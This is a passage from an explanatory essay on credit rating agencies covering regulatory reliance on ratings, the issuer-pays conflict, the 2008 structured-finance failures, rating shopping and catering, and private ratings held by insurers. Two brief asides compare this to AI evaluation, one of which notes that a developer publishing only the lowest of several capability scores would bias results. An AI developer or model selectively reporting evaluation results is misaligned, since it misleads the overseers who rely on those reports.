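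The line also changed what companies did. Jones & Laughlin Steel had planned to sell $40 million of bonds in early 1936, but two agencies rated them just below the line. The company postponed the sale, reduced it to $30 million and got a Baa rating. Bernstein also found that the share prices of companies with speculative debt became about 10% less volatile over the rest of the year, which suggests that some were taking fewer risks to qualify. When a company becomes safer to earn a better grade, the grade is no less accurate, although the company may have given up worthwhile investments.

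A third test uses disagreements between agencies. Many rules and bond indexes use the lower of two ratings or the middle of three, so when S&P and Moody's put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a rating from Fitch can decide whether it counts as investment grade. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) studied these cases among American corporate bonds. Companies were more likely to seek a third rating when it could settle their status, and the rating affected their borrowing costs mainly in those cases. In other cases, a third rating gave investors little new information about credit quality. This suggests that companies bought the third rating to qualify as investment grade rather than to inform investors. However, investors who voluntarily follow an index also care about the investment-grade line, so the study doesn't show that the law caused the whole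 effect.

### Whether ratings became less accurate after 1975

These studies show that the law can make a grade more valuable, but not that agencies then graded less carefully. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) tested whether they did by comparing companies rated before the SEC's 1975 action with companies given the same grade after it. The later group was more likely to default or suffer other credit problems. The link between being rated after 1975 and default was stronger among smaller companies, where a rating mistake would attract less attention and do less harm to an agency's reputation. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2018), companies first rated Baa after 1975 were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than those first rated Baa before.

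This is the most direct evidence that legal reliance inflated ratings, but the 1975 action both gave ratings a new legal use and protected three agencies from competition. The study attributes the inflation to the resulting market power, and this kind of comparison cannot show whether the legal use alone would have had the same effect if the list of agencies had been open. The agencies had also begun to charge issuers only a few years earlier, which gave them a separate reason to rate generously.

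Partnoy's stronger claim, that the informational value of ratings has "plummeted" since the mid-1970s, is harder to defend. From 1981 to 2024, average default rates still rose with each lower grade of S&P's corporate ratings, even though the law relied extensively on ratings for much of that period. Partnoy answers that agencies often downgrade a company only after its troubles are public, and that a downgrade can itself push a company toward default. Both would improve the agency's record without helping an investor who had relied on the earlier grade. The ranking would also stay correct if every grade became one step too generous. AA companies would still default less often than A companies, but a rule with fixed risk weights would require too little capital for both.

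### Reliance that the law did not require

Investors relied on ratings long before any regulator told them to. By 1928, agencies had rated more than 98% of American corporate debt, according to an estimate that Bernstein cites. Some investors had written fixed rules based on ratings. In 1927 an investment trust called United States Shares Corporation promised to hold nothing that Moody's rated below B, and to keep no more than 10% of its portfolio in securities rated below Ba. The trust adopted these limits voluntarily to reassure the people whose money it managed.

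Investors have other reasons to use a common grade. It saves them from repeating the same research, and it gives a client a simple way to limit what a fund manager may buy. Lenders also use grades in contracts. In 2002, S&P surveyed about 1,000 investment-grade issuers in the United States and Europe and found that nearly half had borrowing agreements with terms that depended on their rating. Partnoy argues that this private reliance spread from regulation, but the practices of the 1920s show that it could also arise without regulation.

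In 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers began to include Fitch's ratings when deciding which bonds belonged in its investment-grade index. Some bonds that had counted as speculative moved into the index, although their ratings and legal treatment had not changed. *Why Ratings Matter* (Chen and colleagues, 2010) found that investors paid more for these bonds. Private rules can therefore give a rating value beyond the information it contains, much as the law can. Partnoy, in *The Role of Ratings*, accepts that reform has to address both "regulatory and behavioral overdependence".

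In practice the two kinds of reliance often act together. From 1991 the SEC let money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, hold at most 5% of their assets in second-tier commercial paper, which is short-term company debt rated below the top grade. The funds had already halved their holdings of this paper by the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limit that July, because several companies had defaulted. They then sold almost all of the rest, although the rule let them keep 5%. Partnoy cites figures from two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, showing that the paper fell from 8.2% of the funds' assets in late 1989 to 0.01% in December 1991, and that the extra yield second-tier companies had to pay rose from 21 basis points in June 1990 to 47 in February 1991. Partnoy considers this evidence of a regulatory license, while Crabbe and Post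 suggested that the funds may also have feared bad publicity.

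## The issuer-pays conflict and the failures exposed in 2008

When the law rewards high grades, an agency can lose its incentive to rate carefully, no matter who pays its fees. If the issuer pays, there is a second problem, because an issuer that dislikes its grade can hire another agency next time. Strictly defined, the issuer-pays conflict occurs when an agency bends its own standard to win or keep a paying client.

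Ratings can be too high for other reasons. Suppose a bank wants to sell $100 million of mortgage-backed securities, and a rating agency's model allows AAA ratings on $70 million of them.

- If the agency approves $80 million because it fears losing the bank's business, it has given in to the conflict.
- If it approves $70 million in good faith, but the model underestimates how many homeowners will default, it has made an honest error.
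- If a competitor's equally honest model allows $75 million and the bank hires the competitor, neither agency has bent its standard. Investors still see only the more generous opinion. This kind of selection is the basis of rating shopping.

An investor who holds securities when they fail can't tell whether the rating agency departed from its own standard for the sake of business. To establish a conflict, a researcher or prosecutor needs to know what that standard was and whether the agency departed from it for that reason.

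### Why mortgage securities sharpened the conflict

Agencies had charged companies for ratings since about 1970, but the Congressional Research Service notes that corporate bond ratings were reportedly free of the problems of 2007–2009. The failures were in structured finance, which pools loans or bonds and sells tranches of the pool.

An agency that rates thousands of companies can lose one client without much harm, but structured finance had far fewer customers. The investment banks that put the deals together, called arrangers, chose the agencies and returned with new deals every few weeks. The SEC's economists examined 642 mortgage securitizations and found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of them. An arranger that disliked an agency's methods could therefore take away dozens of future fees. An AI evaluator whose only clients were a handful of large developers would be just as vulnerable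 to losing business over its methods.

The three biggest rating agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities, Senator Carl Levin told a 2010 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. By early 2007, structured finance brought in 53% of Moody's revenue.

Arrangers could also design a security to suit the agency's model, starting with the rating they wanted and then swapping loans and resizing tranches until the model produced it. A retailer can't easily rebuild its business to get a better rating. Designing securities this way makes a model's errors more harmful, even when the agency built the model honestly. If the model underestimates the risk of one type of loan, arrangers seeking the cheapest way to get the rating will fill their pools with that type. The model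 may be accurate for the average loan in the country and still underestimate the risk of the loans that arrangers choose.

Investors were reluctant to buy the lower tranches of mortgage securities, typically rated BBB or A, so arrangers bought and pooled them to create collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they sold in new tranches. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, explains that agencies rated about 80% of these new securities AAA, although the pool consisted mostly of lower-rated ones. The agencies worked closely with the arrangers, advising them on the collateral and the size of each tranche, for a typical fee of $250,000 to $500,000 per CDO.

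### What investigators found

The SEC's staff spent ten months examining S&P, Moody's and Fitch and published its findings in July 2008. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs (SEC, 2008). The agencies did not always record why they departed from their models or who took part in a decision. They appeared to monitor existing ratings less rigorously than they assigned new ones. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that firms without enough staff "often cut corners".

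The missing records matter because an analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, and without a written reason, an examiner can't distinguish that judgment from a favor to a client. The staff also found conflicts of interest that the agencies had not managed properly. Bush recounts in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that some let people with key roles in the rating process join fee discussions, against the agencies' own policies. Five years earlier, according to Bush, an SEC report had concluded that such policies dealt with the conflict effectively.

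The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published internal emails in which S&P's staff discussed rating standards as a way to keep business. In May 2004 an employee reported losing a "huge" mortgage deal to Moody's and blamed S&P's criteria. Another email that August arranged a meeting about changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The emails can't show how often such concerns changed a rating, because investigators chose them as notable examples from a much larger collection.

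The official accounts differed in emphasis. The subcommittee's final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), called the ratings inflated and examined the pressure on agencies to keep market share. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also criticized the users of ratings, who "blindly relied" on them, and found that both banks and agencies had let mathematical models replace judgment. Senator Tom Coburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, stressed incompetence, saying in *Statement of Senator Tom Coburn* (2010) that the agencies "proved they were not up to the task".

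The Justice Department sued S&P for fraud in 2013. It alleged that concern for market share and profits had led the company to inflate ratings, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.5 billion (Lucas, 2023, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*). The total includes payments to states and a California pension fund. Moody's settled in January 2017, paying almost $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

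Neither company admitted breaking the law, but each signed a statement of facts. S&P acknowledged that concern about how updates to its CDO model would affect its relationships with issuers had influenced when it made them. Moody's acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one. These statements are better evidence of the conflict than the emails because they describe what the companies did with their own standards, and S&P's also identifies the motive.

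### How far the AAA grades fell

Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage securities AAA in 2006, more than 30 every working day. At the time of a 2010 hearing, only four American companies had a AAA rating from Moody's. According to a statement at the hearing, reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 had since been downgraded. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 structured finance tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

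The first wave of downgrades, in July 2007, covered hundreds of mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The Senate report found that these mass downgrades helped destroy the market for subprime securities, which were backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit, and set off sales of assets that had lost their investment grade.

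Capital rules made the downgrades more costly for banks. Under US risk weights for loan-backed securities, a bank holding $100 million of an AAA tranche needed $1.6 million of capital. If the tranche fell to BB, the bank needed $16 million. Many banks faced such increases at the same time, while the market price of the securities was falling.

A downgrade is only a change of opinion, and counts of downgrades overstate how much money the holders of AAA mortgage securities lost. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that American mortgage securities rated AAA and without a government guarantee had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is a poor result for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, but the grade was far from worthless. CDOs did much worse, and caused the greatest losses at the firms that had arranged or insured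 them, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG. The least accurate grades were therefore on the securities that depended most on the agencies' models.

### Studies that try to isolate the effect of payment

Even when investigators find that an agency had a motive to inflate a rating, they can't observe how it would have graded the same security if someone else had paid. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) came close to this comparison by using Moody's grade for each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. Moody's switched to charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until 1974. While S&P charged investors, its grades were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

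The mid-1970s increase in S&P's grades was confined to bonds where the conflict was stronger, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its weaker credit gave it more to gain from a favorable grade. If S&P had become more generous in general, grades on the other bonds should have risen too. Issuers who paid for a rating may also have shared private information, which Bush counts among the advantages of the arrangement, but better information should have lowered some grades as well as raised others. The study shows that payment raised grades, but not necessarily that it made them less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

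*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data on 916 CDOs from a leading rating agency to compare the share of each CDO that the agency approved as AAA with the share that its main model would have allowed. The approved share was larger by about 12 percentage points on average. On a $1 billion CDO, that difference would give AAA ratings to about $120 million of securities that the model would have rated lower.

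Griffin and Tang tested whether legitimate factors, such as the record of a CDO's manager, explained these adjustments, and found that they accounted for little. The CDOs that did worst under the model tended to receive the largest upward adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The first pattern alone could mean that the agency distrusted its model's extreme results and moved them toward the average. But if the adjustments had corrected the model's mistakes, the adjusted CDOs should have performed as well as the rest. Of the academic studies, this one fits the strict definition of the conflict best, because its benchmark is the agency's own model, but it has no direct evidence of why the analysts made the adjustments.

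Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings changed as Fitch won business from them. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades predicted defaults less well and matched bond yields less closely. This pattern is easier to explain by the agencies' fear of losing clients than by honest error alone, since there is no obvious reason a new competitor would make honest error worse.

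This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies. Fitch did not enter industries at random, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the data and concluded that differences between industries, rather than competition from Fitch, explained the pattern. Both studies of Fitch's entry also concern company ratings, which performed reasonably well in the crisis.

### The case for honest error

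The agencies' models could have produced many of the bad ratings without any pressure from clients. A CDO's senior tranche is safe if the securities in the pool fail at different times for different reasons. The agencies assumed that the failures would be mostly unrelated, because they expected mortgage repayments in one region to offset losses in another.

Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage securities of equal size, each with a 5% chance of failing completely. Its senior tranche covers 80% of the pool and loses money only if more than 20 of the securities fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss to the tranche is less than one in ten million, and an AAA grade looks cautious.

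Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each security has a 41% chance of failing, and if they don't, each has a 1% chance:

average chance of failure = (10% × 41%) + (90% × 1%) = 5%

Each security is as risky as before. But when prices fall, about 41 of the 100 are expected to fail, and the senior tranche almost certainly loses money. Its overall chance of a loss rises from less than one in ten million to about one in ten. The increase comes entirely from how closely the failures are linked, which an analyst cannot measure with data from years when house prices were rising. The Congressional Research Service lists the lack of data from periods of falling prices among the possible causes of the ratings failure. It also notes that many respected observers shared the agencies' view that prices would keep rising.

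Some of the best-informed participants acted as if they believed the ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the CDO tranches rated safest and lost heavily on them, which is hard to explain if they knew the ratings were false. This is evidence of honest error, but it isn't decisive, because the bankers who arranged CDOs earned bonuses based on volume and could profit from a deal even if the tranche their employer kept later failed.

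The agencies' defense is that selling false grades would ruin their reputation. Investors buy a rated bond only if they trust the rater, so an agency that sold one false grade for $500,000 would risk billions of dollars in future revenue. Agencies also had committees decide grades, set fees by fixed schedules and kept analysts' pay separate from client fees. Bush reports that from the 1970s to the 2000s commentators thought the large agencies had struck a good balance. The New York Times (2008) reported that Moody's described its grades as independent opinions based on published methods and denied going easy on issuers to generate income.

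That argument works better for company ratings than for mortgage securities. A disappointed arranger could take all of its deals to a competitor, so an agency usually risked losing more than a single fee. The penalty for an inflated grade was also distant, because a mortgage security could perform well for years while house prices rose and struggling borrowers refinanced. Bush cites theoretical work which finds that agencies are more likely to inflate grades in a boom, when investors are trusting and an agency has less to lose from a damaged reputation.

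The agencies also point out that they warned the market. Moody's chief executive told Congress that it had published warnings about mortgage lending since July 2003, and in September 2005 S&P published an article on the risks titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" These warnings make deliberate deception less likely, since a company trying to hide the danger would be unlikely to publicize it. But they also weaken the claim that nobody at the agencies could have foreseen the trouble, yet the mass downgrades did not begin until July 2007.

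Every rating model has errors, and who pays the agency can influence which ones it fixes first. Errors that make grades too low bring complaints from arrangers, while errors that make them too high bring more business. If the agency fixes the errors that lower grades faster than those that raise them, its model will become steadily more lenient, even if every analyst uses it honestly. S&P acknowledged this kind of influence on the timing of its CDO model updates. Wrong assumptions about house prices and correlation probably explain why the losses were so large and widespread, but payment helps explain why the agencies were slow to revise those assumptions.

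### S&P's grades after the new business had gone

If fees from new deals fully explained the inaccurate grades, the grades should have become more accurate once there were no deals to win. Lucas tests this with the period from mid-2007 to mid-2009. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and all of 2008 saw just two issues, worth $351 million together.

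S&P's ratings of subprime bonds were still too high in 2008. In April, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in widely followed subprime indexes would lose some principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time. Lucas concludes that only a lack of skill can explain these ratings.

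Lucas worked at Moody's and UBS, and contributed to the UBS research that serves as the benchmark. But the July forecasts were public at the time and proved correct, so the main finding doesn't depend on hindsight. Since 2007, the market prices of the indexes had also implied severe losses on the lowest-rated bonds.

It is less certain that the inaccurate ratings show a lack of skill. S&P had commercial reasons to downgrade slowly even with no new subprime deals. Banks and insurers that held the bonds would need more capital after a downgrade, and Lucas agrees that investors dislike downgrades of what they own. Rapid downgrades could also have helped people who wanted to sue over the original ratings. Lucas considers whether arrangers might have punished S&P by withdrawing other business, but finds this implausible because the arrangers had abandoned subprime lending and their own analysts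 were publishing worse forecasts than S&P's. A simpler explanation is the SEC's finding that agencies monitored old ratings less rigorously. New ratings brought in the large fees, so agencies had less reason to spend money on checking old ones.

Fitch provides a useful comparison because issuers paid it too.

| Bonds that UBS expected to lose money and both agencies rated | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|
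| April 2008, 134 bonds: rated AA- or higher | 21 | 3 |
| April 2008, 134 bonds: rated CC or C | 20 | 51 |
| July 2008, 121 bonds expected to lose everything: investment grade | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008, 121 bonds expected to lose everything: rated CC or C | 23 | 59 |

Fitch's grades were still too high, but they were much closer to the truth than S&P's, so payment by issuers did not force S&P to be so slow. Yet by Lucas's account, Fitch's original grades had been as high as S&P's or higher, because Fitch had used lenient standards to win deals from its larger competitors. This fits the conflict of interest, which would predict generous grades while there was business to win and stricter ones once there was none. The comparison is therefore evidence of a failure of skill or will at S&P after 2007 and of a conflict of interest at Fitch before then.

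Lucas does blame issuer payment indirectly. Lucas argues that for decades S&P could make money without being good at credit analysis, because issuers wanted high grades and regulated investors were content with them, and so its skills decayed. This is hard to test. Lucas's main later evidence is a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that S&P, when calculating how indebted a company was, had included earnings from businesses the company had already sold. If Lucas is right, ending issuer payment would remove a reason to inflate grades but would not restore the lost skills. A reform would also have to give agencies a reason to hire better analysts, such as having to earn part of their revenue from investors.

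## Rating shopping: choosing the most favorable of several opinions

An issuer who publishes only the best of several opinions can get an inflated rating even if no agency loosens its standards. Before 2010, this kind of rating shopping was easy with securitizations. Agencies typically collected their main fee only if the issuer published the rating. An investment bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep an unwanted rating hidden (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*).

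### Why the best of several honest grades is too high

Suppose two agencies rate the same bond, and each is equally likely to be one notch (one step on the scale) too generous or one notch too strict. Neither agency is biased, since its errors average zero. If the errors are independent, both agencies will be too strict a quarter of the time, and at least one will be too generous the rest of the time. An issuer who publishes the better grade therefore gets an average error of:

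(¾ × 1) − (¼ × 1) = +½ notch

With three agencies the average error rises to ¾ of a notch.

Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two scores A and B is their average plus half the gap between them:

max(A, B) = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2

The average is unbiased, so all of the bias comes from the gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, and the average size of a bell-curve variable, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 of its standard deviation. The bias is therefore:

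½ × 0.80 × 1.41σ ≈ 0.56σ

The bias is about 0.85σ for the best of three scores and about 1.54σ for the best of ten. An AI developer that published only the lowest of several capability scores would introduce a bias of the same size in the opposite direction.

Shopping matters most near a legal boundary. If a bond's true quality is one standard deviation below the AAA line, a single honest agency would rate it AAA by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agency makes the mistake is 29% with two agencies and 40% with three.

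The bias from shopping shrinks as the agencies' errors become more correlated. For two agencies whose errors have correlation ρ, the bias is 0.56σ × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.40σ when ρ is 0.5 and 0.18σ when ρ is 0.9. But correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. If all the agencies wrongly assume that house prices won't fall across the country, all their grades will be inflated. Shopping will add little to that inflation, and publishing every grade would do little to reveal it.

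Investors can correct for rating shopping if they know how many agencies the issuer consulted. They would subtract 0.56σ from the better of two scores, and the price they paid would be right on average, although they would still lack the information in the unpublished score. They can't do this when rejected opinions are kept secret. A capital rule with fixed risk weights makes no such correction, and Basel's requirement that banks use the worse of two grades applies only to grades that an agency has released.

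### Complex securities and trusting investors

The bias is proportional to σ, so it is larger for securities that are hard to rate. If agencies typically err by a quarter of a notch on an ordinary company, the better of two grades is 0.14 notches too high on average. If they typically err by two notches on a CDO, the better grade is 1.1 notches too high on average.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model issuers who choose which ratings to disclose. When a security is simple, the agencies nearly agree, and the issuer does best by publishing every rating because more information reassures buyers. When it is complex enough, the ratings differ so much that the issuer gains by hiding the worse ones. Published ratings are then inflated even though every agency is honest. This result assumes that investors don't account for the selection. The model also implies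 that more agencies make the problem worse, and that an issuer may gain by making a security harder to understand.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about competition while assuming fewer naive investors. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency receives an imperfect signal about which it is. The issuer sees the agency's report before deciding whether to buy it, so bad reports stay unpublished. Sophisticated investors understand this, but trusting investors take published ratings at face value and infer nothing from a missing one.

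Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad investments, and every agency honestly reports a signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement | Good investments with a good rating | Bad investments with a good rating | Share of the total that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Two agencies, one good report is enough | 96 | 36 | 27% |
| Two agencies, both reports must be good | 64 | 4 | 6% |

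When one good report is enough, the second agency adds 16 good investments and 16 bad ones to the total. Before any rating, investors already knew the odds were even, and in the model those odds don't justify buying as much as trusting investors buy after seeing a good rating. The second opinion does harm because the issuer can hide it, but it would be valuable if everyone could see it, as the last row shows.

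Competition can still help in this model. A monopoly agency may be able to charge so much for a good rating that lying is profitable despite the risk to its reputation. A competitor lowers that fee, and two honest agencies serve investors better than one dishonest one. Bolton and colleagues find that this can happen only when there are few trusting investors. The benefit disappears in a two-period version of the model, because competition also reduces the future profits that an agency risks by lying.

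Issuers would gain nothing by hiding a bad report if every investor were sophisticated. But investors can be "trusting" without being foolish. For example, pension fund managers have little reason to question a rating if their pay barely depends on returns or if regulation limits them to highly rated bonds.

The model also shows why changing how agencies are paid isn't enough. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the three largest agencies to charge for their initial work on mortgage securities regardless of the grade they gave. In the model, this removes an agency's reason to inflate its grades, but the issuer can still withhold a bad grade unless the agency must disclose it. Agencies paid in advance also have less reason to spend money on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues would add oversight of their methods. The SEC found a similar problem in 2012 when it studied a plan to assign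 agencies to securitizations at random. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC's staff concluded that the plan might fail because issuers could still hire other agencies for supplemental ratings.

### Did securities with one rating do worse?

In the two-agency example, 64 of the 132 investments with a good rating have only one, because the other agency's report was bad. Half of those 64 are bad investments, compared with 6% of those with two good ratings. So if issuers were shopping among honest agencies, securities with a single rating should have done worse than those with two.

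Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 structured finance tranches that CDOs had bought as collateral. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of the tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three, the opposite of the pattern expected from rating shopping. But the kinds of securities that tended to have several ratings were riskier. After adjusting for the type of security and its year of issue, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among AAA tranches, the difference was 13.8 points. Compared with AAA tranches that had two ratings, those with one were 7.7 points more likely to be downgraded, but that difference could have been due to chance.

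Rating shopping could work without any dishonesty. For example, S&P's model for CDOs backed by company debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which let issuers reach their target grades with less protection for investors than other agencies required. In December 2005, S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible rating changes. Only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. A Nomura Securities analyst quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz thought the issuers had probably shopped for ratings.

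Shopping of this kind can't explain most of the failed ratings, because 86% of the tranches had two or three ratings. Griffin and colleagues challenge the shopping explanation more directly in a study of 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Investors seem to have suspected shopping, since they demanded an extra 5.2 basis points of yield when only one of S&P and Moody's had rated a deal. Yet these deals did better. After adjustment for the year and type of collateral, their odds of breaching the terms that define a default were 0.28 times those of CDOs rated by both agencies.

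The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. About three-quarters of the single-rated tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data were ordinary residential mortgage securities, and only 35 were CDO tranches, so their result is weak evidence about CDOs. Their data also end before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010. Neither group could observe why an issuer stopped at one rating. Only 11% of the CDOs in the larger study had a single rating, and bankers may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals to reassure buyers.

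### Separating shopping from catering

An agency caters when it relaxes its own standard to match a more lenient competitor. To distinguish this from shopping, Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions that S&P and Moody's had each used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults were linked differed by 57%. In the wider sample, however, they gave the same grade to 96%, by value, of the tranches that both had rated and at least one had rated AAA.

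When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA securities than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. Moody's also exceeded its own model when S&P's assumptions were more lenient, but by only 3.5%. If both agencies had kept to their own standards, S&P's departures from its model should have been unrelated to Moody's assumptions.

Larger upward adjustments by S&P predicted larger downgrades, as in Griffin and Tang's earlier study, so S&P was probably not responding to useful information about the collateral in Moody's assumptions. S&P's downgrades were also harsher than Moody's on the deals whose collateral S&P had originally considered riskier. The agencies seem to have returned to their first assessments once there was no new business to win. This is good evidence of catering before 2008, though the agencies may have had information about the deals that the researchers lacked.

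Catering depends on the threat of shopping, because an agency has no reason to match a competitor if the client can't leave. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about refusing one questionable deal. The banker hired another agency and still got the two AAA ratings the deal needed. In the data, that deal would appear as a security on which two agencies agreed, so a second rating does not rule out shopping when there are three agencies. Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019) also found signs of catering in securities backed by company loans. Before 2007, the more complex securities were more likely to have two ratings, and the agencies rating them were more likely to have matched each other's grades.

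### Private ratings held by insurers

Rating shopping is easiest to hide when the rating is private. American life insurers now hold large amounts of debt with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and selected investors. State regulators, who set insurers' capital requirements through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still rely on ratings for most bonds, because Congress's instruction to remove them applied only to federal agencies. The NAIC's *Rating Agencies* (2024) explains that since 2004 the NAIC has converted ratings from accepted agencies into its own risk categories without staff review. It stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities after the financial crisis.

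In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing its six broad risk categories with 20 narrower ones. The old system had a single capital charge for everything rated from AAA to A-. The new charges, which took effect at the end of 2021, fit risk more closely and rise in smaller steps, but they also let an insurer reduce its required capital with almost any one-notch improvement in a rating.

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, found that life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew tenfold after the proposal, to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers that stood to lose most from the new charges increased their use of private ratings more than the others did. The two groups should have behaved alike if these ratings served only to keep borrowers' information confidential, as their users say.

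Drexler and Polacek measured rating inflation by comparing privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more. Part of that difference compensates buyers for the risk that the bonds will be hard to sell, which ratings aren't meant to cover, so Drexler and Polacek also compared default rates. From 2020 to 2025, the default rate was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds, equivalent to one notch of inflation. Among investment-grade bonds, the difference was 1.3 percentage points, or three notches.

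These grades were inflated even though investors paid for them. This fits Thomas McGuire's 1995 account of insurers benefiting from overrated bonds. The study does not establish whether insurers shopped among honest agencies or whether agencies relaxed their standards to attract insurers.

Small and mid-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). SFA also reports that the private share of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed rose from 25% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that commercial pressure on smaller agencies could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness" (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025).

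An NAIC study, later retracted, produced the most widely quoted figure on private ratings. It covered 109 securities that the association's own analysts had graded and that moved to a private rating in 2023. About 97% of them got a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the average improvement as 2.74 notches, 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the matter, objects that the sample was tiny compared with the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held.

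Selection bias is a worse problem than the sample's size. An insurer has little reason to replace a grade unless the new one is better, so nearly all of the 109 would have improved even if every agency were honest and no more lenient than the NAIC. The figures may therefore illustrate shopping well, but they can't show how generous the average private rating is. Drexler and Polacek's comparison of defaults is better evidence of that.

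In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* reported that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, was concerned about rating shopping in private credit. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the board was still exploring the risks and had not turned to policy. Board officials also worried that private credit lacks safeguards that have been typical for securitizations since the financial crisis, such as a requirement for several independent ratings. The SEC was investigating Egan-Jones, a major provider of private ratings, and the Bank of England planned to use a stress exercise, with results due in 2027, to examine the role of rating agencies.

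### The NAIC's power to override a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings. The procedure missed its planned January 2026 start, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*, but in August 2026 NAIC staff reported that it was operational, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) sets out the steps:

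1. A regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff identifies a rating that looks unreasonable.
2. If a staff committee agrees, it asks the insurers that hold the security for information. They have 45 days to respond and can get 45 more.
3. The staff analyze the security and assign their own grade. The case continues only if the agency's grade differs from theirs by at least three notches.
4. A group of state regulators hears from the insurer, and from the rating agency if the insurer wishes, and votes on whether to remove the rating.

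The NAIC expects to use this power rarely, in "only the most egregious circumstances". It is therefore a poor remedy for the average inflation of one notch that Drexler and Polacek estimate, which would go unchallenged even across thousands of bonds. They estimate three notches for investment-grade bonds, so more of those could be challenged, but each would need its own case. Insurers could also still shop for ratings, because if regulators remove one agency's rating, the insurer may use another accepted agency's rating of the same security.

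Vetting the agencies could catch a general bias in an agency's ratings that reviews of individual bonds would miss. As of March 2026, the NAIC's only criterion for accepting an agency was registration with the SEC, and it acknowledged in its brief that regulators were relying on agencies "with no oversight". The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers has been helping it design a vetting process, but regulators sent the proposal back for revision in August after a round of public comments.

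## What United States rules used after ratings were removed

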